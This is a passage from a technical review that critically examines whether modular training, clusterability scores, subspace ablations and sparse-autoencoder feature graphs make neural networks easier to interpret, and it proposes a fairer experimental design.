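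Most of the improvement in the table comes from L1 alone. BIMT lowers the logit difference for circles by 7.67 compared with no regularization, and L1 without distances or swaps accounts for 6.60 of that, or 86 percent. For lines, L1 alone accounts for 99 percent.

Sparsity can lower the logit difference without making a network more modular. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and the search keeps the best 20. If only those 20 affect the output, the circuit behaves almost exactly like the whole layer. If all 100 do, the circuit leaves out 80 of them and will probably behave quite differently. The sparser network gets a lower logit difference because fewer of its neurons affect the output, even if those neurons are all densely connected to one another.

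The sparsity of the circuits is an even weaker measure. The unregularized network's circuits have the same sparsity in both tasks, as we would expect if the search keeps a fixed number of neurons and nearly all their connections are non-zero. If K was also the same for every network, the higher values for L1 and BIMT only mean that more of the connections among the chosen neurons had already disappeared in training. Nainani acknowledges that already sparse networks create sparser circuits.

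The gap between a network and its circuit also depends on the size of the scores. If we double the weights and biases in a classifier's final layer, every score doubles and so does the gap, but the predicted digit doesn't change. L1 keeps weights small, so part of the drop from 8.94 to 2.34 may reflect smaller scores rather than better circuits. Dividing the gap by the typical size of the scores would correct for this.

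BIMT also penalizes most connections more than L1 does at the same λ, and none less, because sideways distance only adds to a connection's length. To find out whether the geometry helps, we would have to raise λ for the L1 network until both networks had the same number of connections. BIMT might still do better, since it had lower error than L1 at equal numbers of active neurons in some of the recurrent networks of Liu, Khona and colleagues. But that result concerned accuracy, not how easy the networks were to analyse.

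Nainani raises a different worry about sparsity. A network that has to do the same job with fewer neurons may use more superposition. Each remaining neuron could then respond to a mixture of unrelated inputs, which would make the circuit harder to read even though it is small.

### Smaller circuits for each class

Golechha and colleagues, who train networks to raise C, measured circuits differently. They have revised their 2025 paper and retitled it *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. For each class in CIFAR-10, an algorithm repeatedly removed connections that didn't help the network recognize that class. The effective circuit size is the fraction of the network's parameters that remained.

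On average, the circuits in an ordinary network had 61.25 percent more parameters than those in a modular network trained with four groups. The researchers found similar results for handwritten digits. Smaller circuits are the main benefit that the revised paper still reports, and they matter because a circuit with more parts takes more work to find and check.

The researchers think training more likely restructured the circuits than simply left them fewer connections to include. Rewarding C does remove connections between groups, but only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters run between groups, so deleting all of them would shrink the network by less than 0.4 percent.

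But the figure of 1,024 appears to be wrong. The modular layer connects 64 neurons to 64 others, with four groups of 16 on each side, so 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 connections are inside the groups and the other 3,072 are between them. More importantly, the reply compares these connections with the size of the whole network, when it should compare them with the size of a circuit. Losing 3,072 connections could account for the entire 38 percent if an ordinary circuit has about 8,000 parameters (3 percent of the network) or fewer. A circuit for a single class could easily be that small.

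Missing connections can also shrink a circuit indirectly. Suppose the circuit for ships depends on one group of 16 neurons. In a fully modular layer, only 16 of the 64 neurons in the previous layer can affect that group. Pruning can then remove the other 48, along with the 4,096 incoming weights each has in this network. Most of the network's parameters are in that earlier layer, so a few thousand missing connections could make many more weights unnecessary.

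Smaller circuits help the analyst because there is less to inspect, but circuits might shrink in any network with enough connections missing. One could test this by removing 3,072 connections, chosen without regard to groups, from the same layer of a comparison network. If its circuits shrank just as much, the modules would not explain the shrinkage.

### Whether the groups specialize

Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, reported that their method gave CIFAR-10 networks clusters with smaller, disjoint circuits for the classes. They withdrew the paper in July 2025, saying that some of their interpretations were incorrect and that the techniques did not scale well. They referred readers to the revised 2025 paper, which concludes that modules do not specialize more in networks trained to be modular.

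The evidence comes from two interventions. Turning off every group except one tests whether that group is sufficient for recognizing a class, and turning off only that group tests whether it is necessary. In the modular CIFAR-10 network, one group was both sufficient and necessary for recognizing trucks. Another was almost sufficient for recognizing ships and also helped with airplanes and birds.

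This apparent specialization by class also appeared when the researchers applied the same interventions to groups in an ordinary network. Removing any 16 neurons from a layer of 64 that has to distinguish ten classes will probably harm performance on some classes more than others. Hod and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each cluster with random groups of the same size, and found almost no coherence by class.

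Even a group's real preference for certain classes can be hard to interpret. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* suggests that ships, airplanes and birds share a group because all three have a pointed front. Csordás and colleagues found that networks confuse airplanes with birds and ships, and pointed to the blue backgrounds as an explanation. Turning groups on and off can't show whether the group detects pointed fronts or blue backgrounds.

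The results for language models are weaker still. Gemma-1B, a small Google model that the researchers trained on chemistry questions, hardly specialized by topic with or without modular training. The modular version also performed worse, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that circuits became smaller without a loss of performance in the models tested.

The most striking figures come from GPT-2 small, but they are hard to interpret. The researchers divided the neurons in a layer into four groups and left one group on at a time. For each text sample that the intact model predicted correctly, they counted how many groups the sample relied on. They report that about 30 percent of samples relied on all four groups in an ordinary model, compared with about 1 percent after modular training. Modular training therefore seems to let an analyst ignore most of the layer for most inputs.

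The paper explains the underlying counts in two incompatible ways:

| | What the count means | An ordinary model with many 4s | A modular model with few 4s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption and main text | Groups that can make the prediction alone | Groups are often interchangeable | Groups are less interchangeable |
| Appendix | Groups that cannot make the prediction alone | Predictions often need several groups | Some group is nearly always enough |

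On the first interpretation, modular training reduced redundancy, which would be some evidence of a division of labour. On the second, it may have increased redundancy. According to the appendix, for many samples in the modular model, only one of the four groups failed. Each of the other three was therefore sufficient by itself, and groups that can replace each other in this way don't have distinct functions.

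Another result supports the first interpretation. With only one group switched on in one layer, the modular GPT-2 got 80 percent of samples wrong. If some group were enough for 99 percent of samples, we would expect far fewer errors. But the paper doesn't make clear whether both tests used the same samples, so this result isn't conclusive.

Whichever interpretation is right, the comparison is biased towards the modular model. Its four groups were shaped by training, whereas the ordinary model's groups are arbitrary blocks of neurons. A block containing a random quarter of the neurons will usually do part of every job. A fairer baseline would use the best groups a clustering algorithm can find in the ordinary model.

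The interventions also need a control in which all four groups are off. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, and it can often make a prediction without much contribution from one of them. If the prediction stays the same with every group off, getting that prediction with one group on is no evidence that the group contributed to it.

The researchers conclude that their modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected", apart from smaller circuits and a smaller search space. They suggest that their groups may be at the wrong level of detail, and that future work should detect sub-tasks automatically instead of choosing them in advance. That is possible, but the same explanation could be given for any grouping that fails, which makes it harder to refute the hope that modularity helps interpretability.

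### Linear regions and nearly perpendicular directions

*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* also gives two mathematical arguments that modular networks are simpler. The first concerns linear regions. A ReLU neuron is either on or off, and as long as no neuron switches, the network's output is a linear function of its input. The network therefore divides the input space into regions, each with its own linear function. A layer of n neurons has at most 2ⁿ on-off patterns.

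According to the paper, splitting a layer into modules replaces the layer's number of possible activation patterns with the sum of the numbers for each module. For example, six neurons have up to 2⁶ = 64 patterns, while two modules of three neurons have up to 8 + 8 = 16. The sum is correct for an analyst who studies the modules separately, just as the dials of Simon's faulty safe can be solved one at a time.

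The whole network, however, can have 8 × 8 = 64 regions, because any pattern in one module can occur together with any pattern in the other. For example, if each of the six neurons receives only its own input and switches on when that input is positive, the layer is completely modular and still has all 64 patterns, the most that any layer of six ReLU neurons can have.

Modularity can reduce the number of regions when there are fewer inputs, but not by as much as the paper's sum suggests. With two inputs, each neuron switches along a straight line, and six lines in general position make 22 regions. If three neurons read only the first input and three read only the second, the lines form a grid of 4 × 4 = 16 regions, whereas the paper's reasoning would give 4 + 4 = 8. An analyst can study the four intervals of each input separately only if the modules' outputs combine in a simple way, such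 as by addition. If a later layer mixes them, the analyst may have to consider all 16 regions.

The second argument concerns superposition, which causes little interference when the features' directions are nearly perpendicular. A mathematical result called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that the number of such directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, roughly as

e^(ε²n/8)

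where n is the number of neurons and ε is the tolerated distortion. The paper argues that splitting the layer into modules again replaces one large exponential with a sum of smaller ones, so a modular layer would have exponentially fewer possible features to search through.

This counts only the directions that lie entirely within one module, but a modular weight matrix doesn't confine features to such directions. In the earlier example, three colours share two neurons. If a weight matrix copies the first neuron to one neuron in the next layer and the second neuron to another, it is completely modular, with a C of 1. Yet all three colour directions arrive unchanged (before any ReLU is applied), and each uses both modules. Researchers therefore have to measure whether features stay inside modules.

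The formula is also uninformative for small layers. With ε = 0.5, it gives about 7 directions for 64 neurons and about 7 in total for four groups of 16. A layer of 64 neurons has 64 exactly perpendicular directions, so the formula can't show any reduction at this size. In a layer with thousands of neurons, the gap between the two counts would be enormous, but only if features stay inside modules.

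### Modular networks that learned modular addition

Modular addition is a good test because researchers already know how small networks tend to solve it. The networks place the numbers around circles and add by rotating, as on a clock face. Researchers can therefore check an analysis of a modular network against a known answer.

Liu and colleagues trained an MLP with BIMT to add two numbers modulo 59. The drawing of the trained network shows three parallel modules. In two of them, the representations of the 59 numbers form circles, and in the third they form a bow tie in three dimensions. Earlier researchers had to process the activations mathematically before such circles appeared, but here they are visible in the activity of individual neurons. This makes the network easier to analyse, although Liu and colleagues think it is probably due to the L1 penalty on the representations, which is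 the part of BIMT that encourages sparsity rather than modularity.

Removing one module at a time reduced accuracy from 100 percent to 15.25, 29.33 or 33.67 percent, depending on the module. Random guessing would be right 1.7 percent of the time, so the remaining two modules still carry some information about the answer, but the network needs all three to perform well.

Liu and colleagues compare the modules to majority voting for error correction. The comparison is imperfect, because if three voters usually agree, removing one rarely changes the result. It seems more likely that the network adds up the modules' scores. Suppose a module scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from the correct one on a circle. The correct answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.994, so a small error can make the network choose a neighbour instead. If another module arranges the numbers in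 a different order, most of those neighbours will be far from the correct answer on its circle and will score poorly. Adding the scores widens the gap between the correct answer and those neighbours, and removing a module makes mistakes more common.

These modules are easy to see, but all three help compute the same sum, so damage to any of them impairs the same function. An analyst who studied only one module would learn how it represents numbers, but couldn't predict the network's answers without knowing how the three sets of scores combine.

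BIMT gave a clearer result on a related task, combining permutations of four objects. Only nine neurons in the network's representation of the permutations remained active, which matches the nine entries of a 3 × 3 matrix that can describe each permutation. One of the nine tracked whether a permutation was even or odd. The analyst could connect individual neurons to known mathematics, but the small number of active neurons might again be enough to explain this.

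Golechha and colleagues trained a fully modular transformer on addition modulo 113. It represented the numbers with nearly the same pattern of frequencies as ordinary transformers, which indicates that it learned the same algorithm. The researchers claim that the modular version is much easier to interpret because having n separate groups makes the search for circuits in its attention matrices n times simpler.

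That claim was derived from the score, not tested. Searching a quarter of the connections may well take less time, but the hard part of understanding these networks was recognizing the algorithm. Modular training left the algorithm unchanged, so someone studying the network would still have to come up with the idea of representing numbers on circles.

### Designing a fair test

None of these studies rules out other reasons why a network might be easy to analyse, but their gaps suggest a design for a fair test:

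1. **Choose tasks with known parts.** The two unrelated formulas that Liu and colleagues used are one example. There should also be tasks without separable parts, so that researchers can see whether modular training creates the appearance of modules where none would help.
2. **Train networks with a range of scores.** Researchers could vary the strength of the reward for modularity and train several networks at each strength. Nainani proposed something similar, reducing the number of swaps to see whether the benefit disappeared, but reported no such experiment.
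3. **Match sparsity and accuracy.** Every network should have the same number of non-zero weights in each layer and make about the same number of mistakes. If a layer has four completely separate groups, the less modular networks would have to lose three quarters of their connections too.
4. **Give every network the best available groups.** For ordinary networks, these would come from a clustering algorithm, with random groups of the same size as a further baseline.
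5. **Measure something that the score doesn't already contain.** Analysts who don't know how a network was trained could have a fixed amount of time to study it, then predict its outputs on new inputs or the effect of removing a part.

Matching sparsity is essential because removing connections can raise a score without any learning, as it did for the networks trained on random images in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*. For BIMT, researchers could also assign the connection lengths at random. The overall penalty would be just as heavy, but no set of neurons would be close together, so any remaining benefit could not come from the spatial arrangement.

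Circuit size does not meet the last condition, because modular training directly removes some of the connections being counted. Search time has the same problem when it depends on the number of connections. Predictions are a better outcome to measure because they correspond to what Sharkey and colleagues mean by understanding a network. A small circuit helps an analyst make predictions only if the analyst can work out what the circuit does.

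The analysis should then test whether predictions improve steadily as the score rises. If they do so at equal sparsity and accuracy, a clusterability score would be a useful guide to how easy a network is to understand. If the relationship disappears once sparsity is equal, developers could get the same benefit from pruning, without choosing groups. Predictions might also improve only on tasks with separable parts, and then the score would be useful mainly to people who already know something about how the task divides.

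## Can a network be modular when its neurons are not?

A network can keep two functions separate even when every neuron takes part in both. Its modules are then directions in a layer's activity instead of groups of neurons, so clustering or ablating neurons can miss them. The best evidence for this comes from small recurrent networks trained on cognitive tasks. The evidence for vision and language models is weaker because it doesn't come from damaging the networks.

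### Two quantities in two neurons

Suppose a layer has to carry two independent quantities, a and b. It could give each its own neuron, but it could also use two neurons with the activations

h₁ = (a + b)/√2 and h₂ = (a − b)/√2

The next layer can recover a as (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b as (h₁ − h₂)/√2. If a is 3 and b is 1, then h₁ is about 2.83 and h₂ is about 1.41. When we ablate the first neuron, the next layer computes 1 and −1 instead of 3 and 1. When we ablate the second, it computes 2 and 2. Either ablation changes both values, so neither neuron seems to be specialised for a or b.

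We can instead remove the direction (1, 1)/√2. The activity's component along this direction is (h₁ + h₂)/√2, which equals a, so we subtract a times the direction. The activations become b/√2 and −b/√2, from which the next layer recovers 0 in place of a and leaves b unchanged. Removing the direction (1, −1)/√2 does the reverse, so the two directions show a perfect double dissociation.

Clusterability scores depend on the basis, which is the set of directions along which we describe a layer's activity. Single neurons form one basis, and rotating it (and flipping one axis) gives another, made of the two diagonal directions. Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, and returns both as outputs. If each quantity has its own hidden neuron and every connection has a weight of 1, the n-cut is 0 and Q is 0.5, the best possible scores for two clusters. The rotated version gives the same outputs,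 but all eight of its weights have a size of 0.71, its n-cut is 1.0 and its Q is 0, as in a graph with no clusters.

### When a rotation is harmless

The rotation can leave the network's output unchanged in this example because the neurons only add up their inputs. If we rotate one layer's activity, we can build the opposite rotation into the next layer's weights to cancel it.

A rotation and its inverse don't cancel out if each neuron applies a ReLU in between. If a is 1 and b is 3, neurons that carry them separately pass both through unchanged. In the rotated version, the neurons' totals are 2.83 and −1.41. The ReLU turns the second into 0, so rotating back gives 2 and 2 instead of the original 1 and 3.

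Some linear changes to a layer's activations can pass through a ReLU, meaning that making the change before the ReLU has the same effect as making some linear change after it. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) shows that the only such changes are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. *Relative Representations* (2024) likewise reports that for sigmoid and GELU, two other common activation functions, every such change combines a reordering with a separate multiplier for each neuron. Functions that act on each neuron separately therefore make the neuron basis special. The 2022 paper raises the possibility that this could justify interpreting networks neuron by neuron, but doesn't claim that it does.

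Even if the neuron basis is special, a network's functions may not separate along it. Some parts of a network, including a transformer's residual stream, apply no elementwise nonlinearity. Others are often almost linear. For example, tanh turns 0.1 into 0.0997, so rotating small activations before a tanh gives nearly the same result as rotating them after it.

An analyst also doesn't have to rebuild the network in a new basis. They can rotate the activations, delete some of the new coordinates, and rotate back before the network continues. If they delete nothing, the network runs exactly as before, whatever its activation function.

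### Clusters in multitask recurrent networks

A puzzle about activation functions prompted interest in modules that aren't groups of neurons. Yang and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks on 20 cognitive tasks, such as pointing away from a stimulus or deciding which of two stimuli is stronger. They clustered neurons by how much each neuron's activity varied in each task. In their main networks, ablating a cluster impaired performance on tasks that shared a computation and had little effect on the others.

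Whether such clusters formed depended mostly on the activation function. More than 80 percent of networks with ReLU or softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) had more than five clusters. About 80 percent of networks with tanh, or a non-negative version of it, had only two, the fewest the algorithm allowed. Yang and colleagues suggested studying networks without clusters through the activity of the whole population of neurons instead.

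In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained similar networks on 15 tasks and examined how their activity changed over time. They found that tasks with a common sub-task reused the same pattern of dynamics. For example, several tasks that required remembering a direction used the same ring of stable states, where each position represented a direction.

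The tanh networks also shared dynamics between tasks, but not through separate groups of neurons. Driscoll and colleagues checked whether the same neurons varied in each pair of task periods, and found a similar pattern of relationships in tanh and softplus networks. They concluded that tanh networks have clusters that aren't aligned with neurons. This evidence is correlational, because the ablations they describe in detail were in a softplus network.

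They attribute the difference to whether activations can be negative. Patterns of activity that might interfere with each other should be perpendicular, which means that multiplying their activations neuron by neuron and adding up the products gives zero. If activations can't be negative, the sum is zero only when no neuron is active in both patterns, so each pattern needs its own neurons. If activations can be negative, the products can cancel. For example, the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular even though they use the same two neurons.

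The sign probably doesn't explain everything. Yang and colleagues also found few clusters with the version of tanh that is never negative, and Qian and colleagues found less modularity with sigmoid neurons, which are never negative either. Both functions level off for large inputs, as tanh does, so levelling off may matter too.

### Three levels of modularity

Saha and colleagues turned the claim about tanh networks into a test by ablation. They multiply a layer's list of activations, h, by a square table of numbers, Q (not the modularity score):

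z = Qh

They then divide the new coordinates, z, into three blocks: one for function A, one for function B, and a residual for everything else. The network is modular with respect to A and B if deleting the first two blocks in turn gives a double dissociation. There are three levels, depending on what Q may do:

- **Unit-level modularity:** Q can only reorder the neurons, so each function must have its own.
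- **Orthogonal modularity:** Q can be any rotation, so the functions must occupy perpendicular sets of directions.
- **Linear modularity:** Q can be any reversible linear map within a limit on distortion, so the directions can meet at other angles.

The limit applies to the map's condition number, which is the ratio of the most it stretches any direction to the least. A rotation leaves all lengths unchanged, so its condition number is 1.

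The third level might be needed if, for example, a layer stores a along the direction (1, 0) and b along (0.8, 0.6). These directions are about 37 degrees apart, so no rotation can turn both into separate coordinates. A linear map with a condition number of 3 separates them exactly, calculating a as h₁ − 1.33h₂ and b as 1.67h₂.

The levels are nested because every reordering is an orthogonal map and every orthogonal map is linear. The strictest level at which two functions separate therefore describes how the network arranges them.

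### Learning the map and measuring the damage

For recurrent networks, the method has five steps:

1. Train the network on its tasks, freeze it, and record its activity during tasks A and B.
2. Choose a starting map. For the cognitive tasks, rank the neurons by whether they vary more in task A or task B, and give each task the neurons at its end of the ranking.
3. Adjust the map together with two linear readouts, one that predicts the answers to task A from the first block and one that predicts the answers to task B from the second.
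4. Every 100 rounds, estimate how selectively the blocks affect the tasks, and finally keep the best version, including the starting map.
5. Run the network on 500 new trials per task. At every time step, apply the map, set one block to zero, and reverse the map.

The third step rewards a block for containing enough information for its own task but doesn't penalize it for containing information about the other task, so only ablation can show whether the blocks are separate.

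The double-dissociation index summarizes the damage:

index = smaller intended loss of accuracy − larger unintended loss

If the result is negative, the index is 0. Saha and colleagues trained ten tanh networks to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Without ablation, accuracy was 87.2 percent on both:

| | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Motion block removed | 50.8% | 83.6% |
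| Colour block removed | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual removed | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6. The index is 31.4 − 3.6 = 27.8 points, or about 0.28. The scale runs to 1, but each question has two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. If ablation reduces a network to guessing, the index can't exceed about 0.37.

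### Modules found only after a change of basis

The main comparison uses networks trained on 11 of the tasks from Yang and colleagues. Both the softplus and tanh networks were more than 95 percent accurate on every task. Saha and colleagues tried to separate pointing away from a stimulus from choosing the stronger of two stimuli, because these tasks have no computation in common. They obtained these values of the index:

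| | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus network, 74 percent of neurons were specialized, meaning their activity varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other. In the tanh network only 30 percent were, and ablating them did too much damage to the task they were not specialized for. Searching for a better assignment of neurons raised the tanh network's index only to 0.08, but rotating the same activity gave a clear double dissociation.

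Even rotations failed in the motion and colour networks, where the index was near zero for every block size from 2 to 50 dimensions. Linear maps succeeded with blocks of about 15 of the layer's 256 dimensions, and larger blocks did little better.

These experiments are good evidence that a network can be functionally modular when its neurons are not, but the division is incomplete. Removing the residual in the motion and colour networks lowered performance on both tasks by about 15 points, so an analyst who studied only the two blocks would miss part of the network that both tasks need.

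### Retrieval in vision and language models

The paper's abstract says that ablating subspaces (sets of directions) also dissociates functions in vision and language models. The experiments it describes for these models test retrieval rather than ablation. They show that two kinds of information can be separated, but not that the model uses them separately.

For vision models, Saha and colleagues separated an image's content from its artistic style. They rendered 800 photographs in each of 800 styles, for a total of 640,000 training images. They trained the map to place images with the same content close together in one block and images with the same style close together in the other. They then tested it on 100 new photographs in 100 new styles by finding each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each block. The style ratio is the share of neighbours with the same style in the style block, divided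 by that share in the content block. The content ratio is the share of neighbours with the same content in the content block, divided by that share in the style block. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

For language models, they separated meaning from grammar. The map learned from paraphrases and from sentences with the same grammatical template but different words. The test measures how much better the intended block is than the other at finding the right kind of match, as a fraction of the intended block's accuracy. A score of 0 means no advantage, and 1 means that the other block never finds the match. These are the results for Swin-Base, an image transformer, and GPT-2 XL, counting only the closest match for the language model:

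| | Style ratio | Content ratio | Grammar score | Meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 7.23 | 2.56 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Bounded linear map | 16.08 | 5.26 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Most of the other vision models gave similar results. The exceptions were the ResNets, where no ratio exceeded about 1.4 with any kind of map. The meaning scores need some caution because paraphrases often share words with the original sentence, as the researchers note, so a block could match them partly by vocabulary.

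The motion and colour networks show that retrieval can't replace ablation, because a network can carry information along a direction without depending on it. In a separate test, the researchers used regression to find the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion signal, and another for colour. Each direction explained about 77 percent of the variation in its signal, yet removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

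The researchers also compared the blocks with human brain scans. Style blocks better predicted activity in early visual areas, while content blocks better predicted activity in areas involved in recognizing objects. This suggests the blocks capture meaningful differences, but it doesn't test what the models would lose without them. The paper describes the missing experiment, which is to remove the content block and check whether a model can still judge texture but no longer recognizes objects.

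### Could the search create the modules?

For a layer of 256 neurons, a general linear map has 65,536 independent adjustable numbers and a rotation has 32,640, so the linear map has more chances to succeed. In the cognitive-task experiments, the linear search also started from the best rotation and kept the best map it found, so it was unlikely to do much worse. The increase from 0.37 to 0.47 in the tanh network is therefore less informative than the increase from 0.00 to 0.37.

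Saha and colleagues ran several controls to check whether flexible maps produce modules automatically:

- **Overlapping tasks:** They tried to separate choosing the stronger stimulus from two variants, one with a delay and one with a distracting second input. Even with the most favourable settings for the linear map, the index was at most 0.052.
- **Random maps:** For each of the ten motion and colour networks, they tried 100 random maps that stretched activity as much as the learned one. The average index was 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the learned maps in this test.
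- **Shuffled answers:** They trained new maps after shuffling the motion and colour answers, which gave an average index of 0.010. Shuffling the content and style labels in Swin-Base gave ratios close to 1.
- **Inseparable properties:** They tried to separate an image's exact content from the digit it showed. This should be impossible, because the content determines the digit, and the method failed.

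These controls make it unlikely that the method can separate just any two things an experimenter names. The random maps are the weakest control, since nobody would expect an untrained map to find the right directions. The shuffled labels are more convincing because they use the same search, but they mainly rule out fitting noise. They don't show whether training created the separation or the inputs already contained it. Applying the same method to an untrained vision model would help settle this.

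The limit on distortion may also be too loose. Some of the vision maps had condition numbers of around 10,000, so they stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another. Such a map can make a small difference in the original activity look large, although separation didn't depend on maps this extreme. Rotations don't stretch any direction, so the rotation results are easier to trust.

A near-zero index at the level of neurons is harder to interpret. It could mean that no group of neurons separates the functions, or that the search missed one. Finding the best reordering is difficult, so the method uses an approximation and converts it into a true reordering at the end.

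The new method's most important limitation for an analyst is that someone has to name both functions in advance and supply examples of each, which graph clustering doesn't require. The method can confirm a suspected division, but it can't list a network's modules, and it handles only two functions at a time.

### What a low score on neurons means

If groups of neurons separate two functions, directions in activation space do too, because each neuron is itself a direction. The reverse doesn't hold, so a network with a poor clusterability score may still have modules, even though its neurons don't form clear groups.

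A poor score tells us most about neurons with ReLU or softplus, where separate functions are more likely to have separate neurons. It tells us less about tanh networks, and least about the residual stream, which we can rotate almost freely if we adjust the weights that read from it and write to it. This freedom to rotate may partly explain the near-chance values of C that Golechha and colleagues found in Pythia-70m, if they grouped the positions in the residual stream as they did the neurons.

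If we scored every network in its most favourable basis, any single layer of weights would look perfectly modular, even a random one. A singular value decomposition can rotate the layer's inputs and outputs until each input connects to at most one output. A change of basis therefore needs independent support, such as a double dissociation.

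## Are modules clearer among learned features than among neurons?

Modules should be clearer among learned features than among neurons, because each feature can have its own node in the graph. So far, little evidence supports this. Feature graphs gave readable results in a few small networks, and the features of one language model fall into broad groups by topic. But superposition also distorts the connections between features, and the best-tested groups in a large language model are made up of neurons.

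### Four features in three neurons

Suppose a layer stores four features in three neurons. Features a₁ and a₂ serve one task, and b₁ and b₂ serve an unrelated one. Each feature changes the neurons' activations as follows (this layer has no ReLU, so activations can be negative):

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| a₂ | +0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| b₁ | −0.58 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
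| b₂ | −0.58 | −0.58 | +0.58 |

The next layer reads a feature by multiplying the three activations by that feature's row and adding up the results. If only a₁ is present, its reading is 1 and the other three are −1/3. A ReLU removes the negative readings, as it did for the three colours stored in two neurons.

A graph of the features that linked only those that work together would have two separate parts and an n-cut of 0. In a graph that links the features to the neurons, all twelve edges have the same weight, so each neuron's weight is split equally between the two pairs of features. Grouping neuron 1 with the a features and the other two neurons with the b features gives an n-cut of 1.03, about the same as for a network with no structure. Ablating any one neuron weakens the readings of all four features by a third.

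Changing the basis can't fix this. Each pair of features spans a plane, and two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space always share a line. The subspaces that Saha and colleagues fitted to two named functions therefore couldn't fully separate these pairs. Separating them fully requires more nodes than the layer has neurons.

### What to use as nodes and edges

A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Lasy and colleagues used to find features, can supply the extra nodes. It turns a layer's activations, x, into a longer list of feature strengths, f, and rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction per feature, each multiplied by its strength. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, describe the training loss as

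loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where x̂ is the rebuilt list, ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features, and λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

There are several ways to draw the edges:

- **Virtual weights** multiply together all the weights on the path from one feature to another. They describe the network without reference to any input, so they include links between features that never matter on real data.
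- **Attributions** estimate how much one feature contributed to another on actual inputs. The results depend on which inputs the analyst chooses.
- **Co-occurrence** counts how often two features are active together. It is cheap to compute, but features can occur together without affecting each other.

The meaning of a cluster depends on the measure used to find it. Only virtual weights and attributions can show that a group of features interacts weakly with the rest of the network. Co-occurrence, like correlation between neurons, can only suggest that the group shares a topic or function.

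### A reason to expect modules

Another approach is to keep no more nodes than a layer has neurons, but to choose their directions so that the nodes interact as little as possible. A group centred on Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, developed this idea in two papers. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) start from the fact that many different sets of weights compute the same function, which they call degeneracy. Rescaling a ReLU neuron is one example. Degeneracy also arises when some activations are linear combinations of others, when some directions don't affect the output, and when two ReLU neurons switch on for the same inputs. They propose removing whatever degeneracy leaves arbitrary, and hope that the rest will be easier to interpret.

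The paper also argues that training might favour modules. Singular learning theory predicts that training tends towards solutions with more degeneracy, meaning more freedom to change the weights without raising the loss. Suppose a network has three weights and a loss of w₁². At the minimum, w₂ and w₃ can both take any value, so the network has two full degrees of freedom. If it instead has two weights and a loss of w₁²w₂², then starting with both at zero, either weight can change alone, but changing both raises the loss, so they count as only one degree of freedom. Degrees of freedom in separate modules can't interfere with each other in this way, so a modular network should have more of them, all else equal.

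This would explain why ordinary training might produce modules, which Simon's story of the watchmakers doesn't. But the argument is heuristic, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that low-loss modular solutions may not exist for real networks, or that non-modular ones may be far more numerous. The argument also leaves out any freedom to change the connections between modules.

They use the same reasoning to score divisions of a network into modules. Let ε be the change in loss we are willing to treat as noise. A connection of strength √ε or less counts as zero, and a stronger connection of strength w counts as log(w/√ε). The best division has the lowest sum of these logarithms over all connections between modules.

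For example, if ε is 0.0001, then √ε is 0.01. With logarithms to base 10, a connection of strength 1 counts as 2, and one of strength 0.1 counts as 1. Two connections of 0.1 then count as much as a single connection of 1. They would count only a fifth as much by absolute weight, as in the n-cut, and a fiftieth as much by squared weight, as in C. Giving weak connections this much weight makes sense for interpretability, because the analyst has to track every separate connection between modules, even a weak one. The formula assumes that the connections act independently, which Bushnaq and colleagues say is rarely true.

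### The local interaction basis

The companion paper, by Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), *The Local Interaction Basis*, turns this theory into a method. It works backwards from the last layer:

1. Record a layer's activations on many inputs and rotate them into their principal components, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. Drop directions with almost no variation, and rescale the others to vary equally.
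2. For each input, calculate how a small change in each direction would affect each feature of the next layer. These rates of change form a table called the Jacobian.
3. Stack the Jacobians for all inputs and apply a singular value decomposition. This gives a new set of directions, ordered by how much they affect the next layer. Drop those with almost no effect, and scale the others by the size of their effect.
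4. Measure the strength of each link between features in neighbouring layers with integrated gradients, an attribution method that follows a feature's effect as the activations rise from zero to their actual values. Take the root mean square over all inputs.
5. Take the logarithm of each link's strength relative to the weakest link needed for good performance. Then find the division with the highest Q, using a fast clustering method called the Leiden algorithm.

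The final step uses Q instead of the sum of logarithms, so it only approximates the proposed measure.

The researchers trained five small transformers to add numbers modulo 113, which such networks do by combining waves of several frequencies. Ideally, each module would handle one frequency. This mostly happened in one network, but the researchers had picked it as their simplest case and tuned the algorithm's resolution for it. The modules in the other four were less clear, and the researchers concluded that the clustering is unreliable. Compared with principal components alone, the new basis excluded more directions that had no effect on the output, but its features weren't consistently easier to match to a single frequency.

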